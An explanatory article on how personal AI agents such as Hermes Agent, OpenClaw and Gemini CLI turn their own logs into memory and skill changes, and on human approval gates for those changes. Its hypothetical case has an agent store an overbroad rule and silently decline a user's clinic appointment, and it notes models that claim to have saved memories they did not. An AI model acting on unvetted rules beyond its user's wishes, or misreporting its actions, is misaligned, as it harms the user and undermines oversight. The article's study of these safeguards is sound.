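# Human approval of the memory and action updates that personal AI agents propose from their own logs

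## Why an agent's changes to its own memory are held for approval

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for one person, such as sorting mail, keeping a calendar, writing code or making bookings. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots that answer a single question. An agent works in a loop. It interprets an instruction, chooses an action, observes the outcome and updates its internal state or memory. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software that the model can call, for instance to search a mailbox or run a command.

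Some personal AI agents reread the logs of their own work and draft changes to what they will remember or do next. Depending on the design, these changes either take effect immediately or wait for the user's approval.

### What an agent keeps between sessions

A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, because ordinary use doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it continues a text. Anything the model should take into account about a particular user must therefore be in its context, the text that the agent's program sends with each request. The program keeps files and uses them to build that text.

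The execution log, which is bulkier than a memory entry or a skill, stores the messages, tool calls, results and errors from the agent's sessions. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, a saved session includes the inputs and outputs of every tool call, token counts and summaries of the model's reasoning, according to Google's *Pick up exactly where you left off with Session Management*. A memory entry is a short statement that the program keeps between sessions and loads or retrieves for later ones. *Persistent Memory*, part of Nous Research's documentation for the personal agent Hermes Agent, gives the example "User prefers concise responses, dislikes verbose explanations". A skill is a stored procedure that the agent follows in later tasks, such as the steps for filing an expense claim. It is usually a text file with optional scripts.

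Stored text changes behaviour through the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation. When a session begins, the program reads the memory entries from disk and pastes them into this prompt. The model draws its reply y from a probability distribution p(y | θ, m, x), where θ is the weights, m is the memory text and x is the current request. A new memory entry changes m but not θ. With the line about concise responses in the prompt, answers tend to be short. If someone deletes the line, answers return to their old length in the next session.

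According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, the user of Hermes Agent writes the file that sets the agent's tone, but the agent writes its own notes and the profile of the user. The agent therefore writes some of the instructions it will later receive. The notes file holds only about 8 to 15 entries, all of which go into every session, so one bad entry is a sizable share of the notes the agent relies on. Hermes Agent also fixes the prompt at the start of each session, so a mistaken entry doesn't appear in the prompt until a later conversation, away from the exchange that produced it.

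### Reflection before there was a gate

Having a model write lessons from its own experience goes back to two papers from 2023. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) wanted agents to improve at a task "not by updating weights" but by writing. They treated the model and its memory as together determining how an agent acts, and changed only the memory. One component attempts the task and another scores the attempt. A third reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier lessons, then writes a short account of what went wrong. The program adds that account to memory and the agent tries again.

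Their example comes from a text game in which the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first try, the agent found both objects on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on the lamp, which was still on desk 1. In the lesson it wrote afterwards, the agent said it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next try, it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded, even though it again took the mug first. The agent's diagnosis was therefore doubtful, and the useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location.

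With such lessons, the agent completed 130 of the game's 134 tasks over repeated trials. It also reached 91% on the HumanEval set of programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. No person checked the lessons before the agent used them. This was tolerable in the experiment because the agent usually had some signal of whether an attempt had worked, and its memory held only one to three lessons, for retries of the same task.

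Shinn and colleagues tested an agent on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. When it reflected on its code but had no tests to run, it solved 52% of them, compared with 60% for the same model without reflection. The gap is only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but they plausibly explain that the agent could not tell whether its code was already right and went on to make it worse. A personal agent is often in the same position. It can't run a test to establish that a user prefers trains to planes, so the only available check is to ask the user.

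The other paper, *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), describes 25 characters that ChatGPT ran in a small simulated town. The program saved everything a character did or perceived to a time-stamped list, and the model rated each record's importance from 1 to 10. When the ratings of recent events totaled more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day, a reflection began. The model received the 100 latest records and proposed three questions that they could answer. The program then gathered memories relevant to those questions, and the model wrote general insights from them, citing the supporting memories by number. One insight was that a character named Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15".

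The program stored each insight in the same list as the raw observations, with pointers to the records it cited. These pointers are an early example of provenance, the record of which session, message or source a statement came from. Because insights and observations shared a list, later reflections could use earlier ones as evidence, and the characters built up trees of increasingly abstract conclusions about themselves and each other.

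Reflection made the characters more convincing. A hundred human judges ranked interview answers for believability, and the full system scored 29.89 on a rating scale borrowed from competitive games, against 26.88 for a version that could not use its reflections. But believable answers can be inaccurate, and Park and colleagues also describe errors. A character who knew that a neighbour was running for mayor added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. The same character seldom turned down other people's suggestions for her party, and over time their interests shaped hers, until she said she was keenly interested in literature. An agent that acts for somebody and drifted in the same way would record other people's wishes as its user's.

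Neither system had a person approve the lessons, though Shinn and colleagues noted, in a closing remark on risks, that people could monitor written reflections before an agent uses a tool. Approval is possible because the lessons are written in words. Anyone can read a sentence about their own habits and decide whether to accept it, which they couldn't sensibly do with a change to billions of weights.

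Research on agent memory then grew quickly. Huang and colleagues collected 218 papers from 2023 to 2025, with the sharpest rise in 2025. By 2026, personal agents including Hermes Agent and OpenClaw had adopted background reflection. In *Memory overview*, OpenClaw's developers acknowledge the simulated-town research. They used to leave background reflection off unless a user asked for it, according to an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, but now turn it on by default.

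### Why a wrong memory is worse than a wrong answer

A wrong memory continues to affect the agent after the conversation ends. When an agent gives a wrong answer, the user may believe it, but they can see it and have a chance to object, and the error ends with the conversation unless something stores it.

In a hypothetical case, Marta tells her agent, "Nothing before ten this week, I'm on nights." That evening the agent rereads the log and stores the entry "User does not take appointments before 10:00", leaving out that the restriction applies only to that week.

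Over the next month the agent offers only later times to everyone who writes to Marta. She has no reason to object to a meeting at eleven, so she accepts. The agent rereads its logs, finds a dozen bookings, none before ten, and stores a stronger entry: "Decline morning appointments without asking."

In May a clinic offers Marta its only free slot of the month, at half past eight. The agent declines it, and she never finds out about the offer.

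The March entry was reused, and it also produced the evidence for the April entry. The dozen bookings are all real, so anyone who checked the April entry against them would find it well supported. The mistake is visible only in one message from a Monday, which by then is far back in the log.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that an error stays within one retrieval when a system only looks things up in a fixed store, but that errors are "cumulative and persistent" when an agent rewrites its own memory. They distinguish semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts a fact, from procedural drift, in which an agent reinforces a poor way of doing things. Marta's agent shows both. The paper offers a conceptual framework and no experiment, so it cannot settle how often or how fast such errors compound. Its argument rests on the fact that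 the output of one session is the input to the next reflection, which is hard to dispute.

Developers already guard against part of this feedback loop. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, OpenClaw removes recalled memories from its transcripts before mining them, so that the agent cannot relearn an old memory as a new one. This prevents the simplest form of the loop, in which the text of a memory is copied back into memory. It would not have helped Marta, whose agent's memory came back as a pattern in her calendar.

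Users can easily miss errors in an agent's memory because they read its replies but rarely its system prompt. The conversation is an unreliable guide to what the agent has stored. A model may claim to have saved something when it has not, which is the first problem listed in Nous Research's troubleshooting advice. A review that runs after the conversation can also save an entry that nobody mentioned. Nous Research presents its approval setting as the answer to a complaint in a user's voice, "the agent saved a wrong assumption about me".

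Memory entries are lines in a text file, and deleting a line is easier than retraining a model. But users can delete an entry only if they know it is there, and deleting it does not undo its earlier effects. If Marta removes the March entry, the April entry stays in force, and removing both does not bring back the appointment.

### The path from log to later use

An approval design puts a person between the drafting of a change and its effect. The full path has six stages.

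1. The program records a session in the execution log.
2. In a reflection pass, a model rereads logs or recent conversation and drafts lessons, facts or actions.
3. Each draft becomes a proposal: a change to memory, to a skill or to the world (a message to send, say) that has no effect until someone approves it. Proposals wait in a pending store.
4. An approval gate, which is program code, stops the change from taking effect until a person decides. The person may see a diff, a display of the lines that the change would add and remove, and perhaps the provenance as well.
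5. If the person approves, the program writes the entry or skill, or carries out the action. If the person rejects the proposal, nothing changes.
6. Later sessions use what the program stored. Those sessions produce new logs, and the path begins again.

It matters that the approval gate is code, because a line in memory telling the agent to ask first is only text, which the model may fail to follow. OpenClaw likewise tells its users that a memory can preserve the context of an approval but does not enforce one. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental Gemini CLI feature that covers the whole process for memory and skills, from logs to approval.

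### Approval, notification and correction

People use the word "control" for three arrangements that protect the user to very different degrees. With approval, the change waits for the user's decision. With notification, the change takes effect and the program tells the user afterwards. With correction on request, the change takes effect and the user can find and edit it later. If the user does nothing, the change never takes effect under approval, but it stands under the other two. Where correction is the only control, the user may not know that the change exists.

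An approval gate would have shown Marta the March entry, "User does not take appointments before 10:00", before the agent acted on it, ideally while she still remembered what she had said, and she could have refused it. A notification might have shown her the same sentence, but with the rule already in force. It might also have told her very little, because the standard notice in Hermes Agent is a generic statement that memory has been updated. A correction tool would have helped only once she began to wonder why she had no morning appointments.

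Approval requires more effort from the user than notification or correction. The user has to review every proposal, including the many that are fine, and the good ones are delayed until then. People who approve many requests also give each one less attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Notification and correction require almost no effort until something goes wrong, which helps explain why developers often choose them as the default. Hermes Agent offers all three controls and saves new entries without asking unless the user turns approval on. OpenClaw's scheduled process rewrites the long-term memory file without prior approval, keeps a copy of the old version and writes a summary of the changes for people to read afterwards. Google applies no drafted memory or skill without the user's approval, but the user has to switch on the feature that drafts them.

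## How an agent turns its logs into proposals

Before anyone can approve a proposal, a program has to choose when to reread the logs, which ones to open and what to show a person. These choices matter as much as the approval itself, because people can judge only what the program shows them and won't find out if it overlooks something useful.

### When a reflection pass runs and what it reads

Some agents reflect on a schedule. OpenClaw does so at 3 a.m. every day by default, and its developers call the process "dreaming" (Anthropic calls a Claude feature "dreams"). Other agents reflect in response to events. Hermes Agent runs a background review after a conversation, and the characters in *Generative Agents* reflected once enough important things had happened to them.

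Auto Memory, a Gemini CLI feature, starts in the background when the user opens a session. It reads only earlier sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten messages from the user.

The three-hour wait is probably there to let a conversation finish. Suppose a user tells the agent at 2:00 to run the tests with one command, then corrects it to another at 2:20. A pass that read the log in between would propose the wrong command. The wait also means that a lesson from the morning can't reach the inbox before the afternoon. The ten-message minimum keeps out trivial sessions, but people sometimes state an important preference in a very short one. If Marta had mentioned her night shifts in an exchange of two messages, Auto Memory would have skipped it, though in her case that would have turned out better.

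A pass also has to avoid rereading the same logs. Auto Memory records which session versions it has processed, and a lock file prevents two copies of the program from extracting at once. Stafforini's *An AI journal that reads its own logs* describes a skill he wrote to find material for a public diary in his Claude Code and Codex sessions. The skill looks for log files modified since its last run. But Claude Code changes the modification dates of many old files whenever it starts, so filtering by those dates alone returned thousands of sessions from January. His script therefore also reports when the first user message in each session was sent, and the model that sorts the results has to ignore the old sessions.

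On its first run, Stafforini's skill had about 50 sessions to review, too many to fit in the main conversation. It passed them to a subagent, a separate model run with its own context, which skimmed excerpts, read parts of the promising files and returned eight candidates. Stafforini then chose which of them the agent should write up. The results were diary posts, not memory entries, so a bad choice would not have changed the agent's later behaviour. But the same order of work could also suit memory, because Stafforini had less to read when he chose from a short list before the agent wrote any drafts.

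Some parts of a log deserve more trust than others, because it contains web pages, emails and the output of scheduled jobs as well as the user's own words. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, dreaming takes in only interactive sessions, not those of scheduled jobs or subagents. It also drops any candidate whose provenance is marked "untrusted" or "system", however high the candidate's score.

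Logs also contain secrets. Google instructs the model that extracts memories to redact passwords, tokens and credentials, and never to copy large tool outputs word for word. Such an instruction is weaker than a filter in code, because the model may miss something. It also protects only the draft, because excerpts from the transcript may already have gone to the model that does the redacting. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's documentation said that the program would redact personal and sensitive content before dreaming read a transcript, but the current edition says that it doesn't mask secrets at that point. OpenClaw could therefore be picking its memories from material that includes a password a user pasted into a chat.

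### From a session to the inbox in Gemini CLI

Once Auto Memory has its list of eligible sessions, it starts an extraction agent, a background run of a small Gemini Flash model. The agent opens the sessions that seem to contain lasting facts or repeated procedures. By default it drafts nothing unless the evidence is strong, and Google says that many runs leave the inbox empty. This default is sensible because each weak draft takes up a reviewer's attention.

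The drafts come in two forms. For a procedure that the user has walked the agent through more than once, the extraction agent writes a new skill file. For a change to memory or to an existing skill, it writes a patch, which is a diff saved as a file. A patch might look like this (the example is invented):

```diff
- Run the tests with `npm test`.
+ Run the tests with `npm test -- --runInBand`; parallel runs
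+ fail on the shared database.
```

The extraction agent can only put drafts in the inbox. It can't edit the live memory files, settings or credentials. Gemini CLI tries out each skill patch before showing it, so the user doesn't waste time on one that no longer fits the file. For memory patches, it checks that the target is on a list of permitted files.

When new drafts are waiting, Gemini CLI displays how many there are. The user opens the inbox with `/memory inbox` and finds new skills, skill updates and memory updates in separate groups. They can read a new skill in full, then discard it, keep it for the current project or make it available in all their projects. Memory patches are either "private", which change the memory of one project, or "global", which change the user's personal file. A mistake in a global patch does more harm, so global patches deserve a slower reading. An approved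 memory change takes effect in the current session, and an approved skill in the next.

Google reserves the inbox for what Auto Memory infers from past sessions. If the user explicitly tells the agent to remember something, the agent can edit the memory file directly, without going through the inbox. This division makes sense because a user who has just given an instruction doesn't want to approve it again. But the agent still chooses the wording, so a direct edit can drop "this week" from "Nothing before ten this week" as easily as a reflection pass can.

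The most important limit Google lists is that quality depends on the model's ability to tell "durable patterns" from "one-off incidents". This is hard partly because the two can look the same in a log. If a program failed to start and the user fixed it by clearing a cache, the log doesn't show whether the failure will recur. Waiting for repetition helps with procedures, which is why Auto Memory looks for recurring workflows, but it helps less with facts. A user may mention a lifelong allergy only once, while the dozen late bookings in Marta's calendar didn't reflect a lasting preference. The user can often tell immediately whether something in the log is lasting.

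Auto Memory also can't propose changes to the instructions that a team shares in a project. Each project has its own inbox, so someone who works on six projects has to check six inboxes. Drafts stay in the inbox even after the user switches Auto Memory off.

Few people have been able to try any of this. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) date the inbox for skills to April 23 and the Auto Memory inbox to May 12. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans on June 18. Organisations with a Standard or Enterprise licence and holders of paid API keys keep their access, according to a Google statement quoted in FOSS Force (2026). Most individual users therefore had the full inbox for about five weeks, and only if they had switched on an experimental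 setting.

### Promotion by score in OpenClaw

OpenClaw selects memories with a formula and does not ask for approval. It keeps dated daily notes and a separate long-term memory file. Its dreaming process moves material from the notes to the file, which the developers call promotion. According to OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference*, the program can automatically insert up to three promoted entries into a conversation when they closely match what the user is discussing. It never does this with daily notes or transcripts.

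The process has three phases, named after stages of sleep. In the light phase, OpenClaw reads recent notes, transcripts and records of earlier memory searches, removes duplicates and lists candidates for long-term memory. In the REM phase, it summarises recurring themes. Neither phase changes long-term memory. In the deep phase, OpenClaw scores the candidates, with a small bonus for those that appeared in the earlier phases, and writes the successful ones to the long-term file.

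The score is a weighted sum of six signals, each between 0 and 1. OpenClaw has kept the same weights across editions of its documentation. The last two columns of the table show the calculation for an invented candidate.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Example value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Average quality of the match when a search returned the entry | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
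| Frequency | Number of short-term signals the entry has collected | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Query diversity | Number of different searches that returned it | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| Recency | Freshness, which fades with time | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Consolidation | Recurrence over several days | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.060 |
| Conceptual richness | Density of concept tags | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **0.792** |

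A score of 0.792 would have just missed the threshold of 0.8 that OpenClaw's *Memory* gave for the nightly run in July 2026. With a recency of 1.0 instead of 0.9, the candidate would have scored 0.807 and passed. The current edition of *Memory* gives a threshold of 0.75, which the candidate meets with either recency value. The candidate must also have come up in at least three searches, with at least three different queries, however high its score.

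Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.75 gives an entry much longer to be promoted. OpenClaw gives recency a half-life of 14 days. If the signal decays exponentially, a value of 0.9 means that the entry is about two days old. With the other five signals fixed and no bonus from the earlier phases, the example's score would have stayed above 0.8 for roughly one day, but it stays above 0.75 for nine to ten days. With nightly runs, the entry would have had perhaps one chance at promotion under the old threshold and has nine under the new one.

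A user can preview the candidates for promotion by running `openclaw memory promote`, which prints them in ranked order and writes nothing unless the user adds `--apply`. A related command breaks down the score of a single candidate. The nightly run promotes whatever qualifies, whether or not the user has looked, so the preview isn't an approval gate. It is also inconvenient, because OpenClaw requires the user to stop the Gateway, the background service through which the agent runs, before using the command and to restart it afterwards. Someone who did this every evening could catch a bad candidate in time, but would have to find the daily note it came from and correct it there.

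### Frequent use is not evidence of truth

None of the six signals measures whether an entry is true. OpenClaw's *Memory dreaming*, an early description of the feature, explains that the program records every hit in a memory search, the number of recalls and the quality of the match. Even a false entry therefore gains points each time the agent looks it up.

Marta's mistaken entry would score well under this system. Every time somebody asks her for an appointment, the agent searches its notes for her preferences and finds the line about ten o'clock. The line matches the search closely, so relevance is high. People write to her about dentists, parents' evenings and lunch, so the queries are diverse. They write on different days, which raises consolidation. After two busy weeks, the line is among the highest-scoring candidates in the file, because the score doesn't depend on whether the line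 is correct.

A true entry can fail because the agent rarely searches for it. If Marta mentions once that she is allergic to penicillin, her agent may not need to look this up for a year. The entry then won't reach the required three searches before OpenClaw's maximum age of 30 days for candidates. The fact remains in the daily note, where a search might still find it, but it doesn't enter long-term memory.

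Scoring entries by use is still a reasonable way to deal with clutter. A long-term file has limited space, and an entry that nobody needs shouldn't take up room, even if it's true. Heavily used entries may also get more scrutiny, because the agent acts on them and the user sees the results. But this only helps when the results look wrong to the user, and a meeting at eleven didn't look wrong to Marta.

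OpenClaw's other safeguards don't solve the problem. Before writing, the program rereads the daily note and skips a candidate if someone has deleted the line. That helps only users who already know about the error. The provenance gate establishes who said something, and Marta did say it. In July 2026 the documentation also described verdicts of "helpful", "neutral" or "harmful", which OpenClaw turned into recommendations to promote, defer or reject an entry. Those verdicts would have come closer to what matters, but the current version no longer mentions them.

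### Duplicates and contradictions

A new candidate may repeat or conflict with what memory already contains. OpenClaw used to add promoted entries to the end of the long-term file without changing the old ones. It now passes qualifying candidates to a model, which compares them with the file and decides whether to add each one, merge it with an existing entry or replace an existing entry with it.

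The model returns only these decisions. The program then assembles the text from the candidates' own sourced entries, each of limited length. This is a good precaution against the semantic drift that Lam and colleagues warn of, because a model that can't rewrite the memory has fewer opportunities to distort it. OpenClaw also rejects a rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the earlier entries or that omits the source reference for a promoted entry. If the rewrite fails these checks, the program adds the new entries at the end instead, so two entries that contradict each other can both stay in the file.

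Each rewrite can remove up to a quarter of the entries, so one night's run could delete three from a file of twelve. Replacement also tends to favour the newer statement, which is correct if someone has moved house but not if they are only working nights for a week. If Marta's file already said "Prefers early appointments", the new line could replace that true entry.

A patch like those Auto Memory drafts handles this better, provided that somebody reads it. It shows the old line and the new one together, so the user can see that approving the new line removes the old one.

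The agent can also keep both statements and record when each applies. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, instruct their agent to do this when two rules fit situations that look alike but call for different actions. The agent writes one rule with two branches, each beginning with something a later agent can observe the customer say or do. It must copy both actions word for word from rules that have already proved correct. For Marta, the branches would be "on nights" and "not on nights", which is close to what she meant.

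### Waiting for the outcome

Tablan and colleagues' approach differs more fundamentally from Google's and OpenClaw's because their agent writes to memory only after a task is over and it has learned whether it succeeded. If the agent tries to save something during a conversation, the program acknowledges the request but stores nothing. This is meant to keep "confident mistakes" out of memory. No person approves the lessons, so the study covers what goes into a draft but not how it is reviewed.

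The agent was tested on the 97 banking tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. Another model plays the customer, and the agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. A task counts as solved if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. The agent attempted each task four times, and it attempted every task once before attempting any a second time.

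Tablan and colleagues compared three versions. The first had no memory. The second received only a success or failure signal after each task. The third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

What the agent may write depends on whether it succeeded and, if it failed, whether it received a correction. After a success, it stores one rule in the form "when this situation arises, then do this". The program gives it a list of the actions that changed the database, so that it credits the step that solved the problem rather than the last step it took. After a failure without a correction, it may record only what to avoid, and its instructions prohibit guessing the right answer. After a failure with a correction, it receives a comparison between what it did and what it should have done. If its rule leaves out a decisive detail, such as the name of a card, the program rejects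 the rule and lists what is missing.

| Model and version | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, told whether it succeeded | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, also given corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, also given corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

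On the first attempt the three Mistral versions were about equal, solving 6, 5 and 9 tasks, as one would expect with an empty memory. By the fourth attempt, the version that had only its results solved 14 tasks and the version with corrections solved 23. Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections went from 26 to 48.

Giving an agent only the result of its attempt brings a small and rather uncertain gain. Tablan and colleagues put it at 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.2. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 5 when given only results and 22 when given corrections. An agent told that it failed can rule out one approach, but it still has to find the right one. When the version given only results did solve a task, though, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the version given corrections.

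The results for corrections also call for caution. The agent met the same 97 tasks four times, and after each failure it received the exact actions that would have worked. Given that help, 23 out of 97 is a modest score, and it shows that an agent can have a correct lesson in memory and still act wrongly. Tablan and colleagues argue that their agent did more than store answers, because the simulated customer varies from one attempt to the next and each model improved when it read the other's memory. The first reason is fair, but the second is weaker than they suggest, since both models faced the same tasks. They acknowledge that they didn't test unfamiliar types of task. They also ran each version only once, and their employer, The Memory Company, makes the memory system they tested.

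*Learning on the Job* did not test an agent that reflected without knowing the outcome, so it doesn't show how much the outcome adds to self-diagnosis. The Rust experiment by Shinn and colleagues comes closer to that comparison, and reflection without a test seemed to do more harm than good there. The design of *Learning on the Job* does show how knowing the outcome helps an agent decide whether to write "do this" or "don't do this", which it would have to guess from the log alone. A correction also shows the agent what to do instead.

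Personal agents rarely get such clean feedback. In the benchmark, a program compares the result with the right answer and is never wrong. Tablan and colleagues note that outside the benchmark, signals arrive "late, missing, or wrong". One of their examples of everyday feedback is a person editing the agent's draft before sending it, which is probably the closest most personal agents will get to a correction.

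Some everyday feedback is worse than none. If the agent had waited for outcomes before running its reflection pass, it could have counted each of Marta's late bookings as a success and kept the false entry. But none of those bookings showed whether she would have taken an earlier slot.

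## How a proposal is stored, shown and applied

Hermes Agent's approval setting, `write_approval`, would have given Marta the chance to correct her agent's mistake, which the agent couldn't have corrected from the bookings. How much the setting protects users depends on details such as how long a draft can wait for approval and how much of it they see.

### The background review

Hermes Agent can change its memory at two points. While it works on a request, the agent can save something by calling its memory tool. After a turn, the program may also start a background review, a separate run of the model that rereads the conversation and decides what to save.

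By default, the review uses the same model as the conversation and rereads all of it. The model's provider can reuse text it has just processed, which lowers the cost. A user can instead send the review to a cheaper model, which Nous Research says cuts the cost by a factor of three to five. The cheaper model gets the latest turns word for word and a summary of the older ones. In the developers' tests, it saved the same memories as the main model and nearly the same skills. But a summary can lose words that limit a statement, such as "this week", and the reviewing model can't restore them.

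The review can read files and change memory and skills, but by default it can't run commands or send messages. Users can allow more tools by name, and Nous Research recommends tools that show a person a proposal over tools that act directly. Users who don't want unprompted saves can turn off automatic reviews and start one themselves with `/refine`.

If the model runs on the user's own graphics card, the review waits until the machine is idle so that it doesn't delay the next reply. Closing the program loses any review still waiting. A proposal already drafted is safer, because the program keeps it as a file on disk.

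### When the program saves, asks or waits

The approval gate is off by default, and memory and skills have separate switches. The table shows what Hermes Agent does with a change in each case, where "stage" means to put the change in the pending store.

| Gate | Where the change comes from | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | The agent, during a conversation | Saves at once | Saves at once |
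| Off | Background review | Saves additions at once, stages edits and removals | Saves at once |
| On | The agent, with the user at the command line | Asks at once | Stages |
| On | The agent, on a messaging platform or in a script | Stages | Stages |
| On | Background review | Stages | Stages |

The program can ask for approval immediately only when someone is at the command line. A background review starts after the agent replies, when the user may have left. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* lists at least 21 messaging platforms where people can talk to the agent, so many users will rarely be asked immediately and will have to open the list of pending changes themselves.

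As the second row of the table shows, a background review can't edit or remove a memory entry without approval, even when the gate is off. This is presumably because a user can delete a bad addition later, whereas a bad removal destroys information. But the rule works against Marta. Her false entry was an addition, so Hermes Agent would have saved it without asking under the default settings. If a later review then proposed removing the entry because her night shifts had ended, the removal would wait for her approval. Someone who has never turned the gate on may not think to look for a list of pending changes. They can at least set the program's notices to include a short preview of what the agent saved.

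The memory files are limited to 2,200 characters for the agent's notes and 1,375 for the user's profile. When a new entry doesn't fit, the memory tool rejects it, and the agent has to shorten or remove older entries in the same batch of changes. As the files fill up, additions therefore tend to come with cuts, and the user has to judge both.

### One entry from draft to prompt

Suppose Marta has turned the gate on and talks to her agent through Telegram. On Monday she writes "Nothing before ten this week, I'm on nights", and the background review drafts its entry. The program first scans the entry for signs of an attack, such as an instruction to send passwords somewhere. The entry is wrong but not malicious, so it passes. The program then saves a pending record, a small file with the following fields, shown here with invented values.

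| Field | Value in Marta's case |
|---|---|
| ID | 3f9a1c7e |
| Action | Add an entry to the user profile |
| Exact content | User does not take appointments before 10:00 |
| Summary | User does not take appointments before 10:00 |
| Origin | Background review |
| Time | Monday, 20:14 |

The proposal's exact text matters most. If Marta approves it, the program writes that text to the file without asking the model to generate the entry again, so the saved entry is the one she read.

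The user types `/memory pending` to list her pending proposals. The list marks those from the background review as `[auto]`. She then types `/memory approve` or `/memory reject`, followed by a proposal's ID or by `all` to approve or reject every proposal at once.

None of the fields in the table points to the message behind the entry. The origin field shows that the save was unprompted, but Marta has to remember what she said on Monday. She probably will that evening, but by Friday she may have forgotten the details and find the entry plausible because she still remembers turning down early appointments.

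If Marta approves the entry, it goes into the profile file immediately but reaches the prompt only in the next session. At the command line, each launch starts a new session. On a messaging platform, a chat is one session that continues even after the computer restarts and can run for weeks unless the user types `/new`. So Marta could approve the entry while it was true, and the agent might start acting on it only after her night shifts had ended.

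### Approving one exact change

An addition is fairly easy to apply late because it doesn't depend on the wording of another entry. Edits and removals do, because the agent identifies an existing entry by quoting a fragment that appears only in that entry. This works well when the change is applied immediately, but after three days in the pending store, the fragment may match an entry with a different meaning.

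Suppose the false entry is already in Marta's profile, and a background review proposes to remove it, identifying it by the words "before 10:00". Before looking at the proposal, Marta opens the file and corrects the entry to read "User does not take appointments before 10:00 when working nights." The words still match, so if the program relied on them alone, approving the proposal would delete her correction.

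Hermes Agent prevents this by recording the full text of the entry that the change targets. According to Nous Research, `/memory pending` shows this text, and the program applies an approved change only if the entry still has it. Otherwise, the program refuses the write and leaves the proposal in the list for the user to reject. It also refuses edits and removals staged before the developers added this check, since it has no recorded text to compare them with. Programmers call similar faults "time of check to time of use" faults, in which a program checks something and then acts on that check after the thing has changed.

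Because of this check, correcting a spelling mistake in an entry invalidates any pending change to it, and the agent has to draft the change again. That extra work seems worthwhile to avoid losing a fact. After each approval, Hermes Agent also prints the full text of every entry it has overwritten or removed, so the user can restore any of them by hand.

Nous Research has also withdrawn an operation called `replace`, which caused a different kind of loss. The agent quoted a fragment and supplied new text, and the program overwrote the whole entry containing the fragment. Models often used `replace` as if it changed only the fragment. Nous Research encourages entries that combine related facts, so one such mistake could erase several.

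A memory entry might read "Works as a nurse. Lives in Leeds. Allergic to penicillin." A model that learns of a move might quote "Lives in Leeds" and supply "Lives in York" as the replacement. The entry would then contain only "Lives in York", without the job or the allergy. A reviewer who saw only the new text would read a true sentence and approve it. They would need to see the old entry beside the new one to catch the mistake.

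The remaining operation, `patch`, changes only the words that the agent quotes. To rewrite a whole entry, the agent has to quote all of it first. Nous Research says in one passage that `replace` proposals that were already waiting when it made the change still apply, and in another that the program refuses any without a recorded target.

### A short entry and a long skill

A memory entry fits in a chat message, but a skill may run to many pages. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes a warning that the program gives the agent when a skill's main file passes about 24,000 characters, roughly eleven times the limit for the agent's entire notes file. Hermes Agent therefore stages every change to a skill when the gate is on, even if the user is at the command line and could answer at once.

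The list of pending skills gives each change one line. For a new skill, the line can contain its name, description and size, as in this invented example:

`create 'expense-claims' — File monthly expense claims from receipts (6 KB)`

The description comes from the skill file, which the agent wrote. A user who approves the skill based on this line is trusting the agent's own account of its work. For example, step seven of the skill might have the agent submit any claim under £200 without asking. Even an accurate description could leave that out, because one line can't cover every step.

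For a small edit, the line shows how many lines the change would add and remove. If the agent raised the limit in step seven from £200 to £2,000, the user would see one line added and one removed, the same as for a corrected spelling mistake.

The command `/skills diff` shows the whole change, except on messaging platforms, where Nous Research shortens the diff to fit the chat. To read the rest, the user has to go to the command line or open the pending file, but they can approve the skill from their phone without doing either. Reading the full change matters more for a skill than for a memory entry because a skill may include scripts that the agent will run. The one-line summary makes it easier to skip that reading.

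Hermes Agent also has a setting that scans skills written by the agent for dangerous patterns. This scanner is independent of the approval gate, though people could mistake one for the other. A user who turns on only the scanner still won't see new skills before the agent can use them.

### One memory at a time in Augment Code

Augment Code, which makes an AI assistant for programmers, has users review individual memories inside the chat. According to *How we built Memory Review* (2025), the company's agents used to save memories without showing them to the user, who could check them only by opening the raw file, and useless entries piled up. Now the agent drafts a memory, and the summary at the end of the turn shows a button such as "1 Pending Memory". Clicking it opens a screen in the chat where the user can approve, edit or discard the memory. The company announced the feature for Visual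 Studio Code and the JetBrains editors in September 2025 (*Agent Memory Review*, 2025).

This is a good time to ask because the user has just had the conversation and can compare the draft with what they said. If Marta saw the entry directly below her own message, she would very likely notice that "this week" was missing. She would also have only one sentence to read, so a wrong detail would be easy to spot.

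Problems that involve several entries are harder to see when the user reviews proposals one at a time. A new memory may contradict or repeat an older one that isn't on the screen, so a user could make a sensible decision about each draft and still end up with a file full of repetition. Old entries that are no longer true never come up for review, because only new drafts prompt one.

The company doesn't report how many people click the button or how many drafts they discard, so its account explains the design but gives no evidence that memories have improved.

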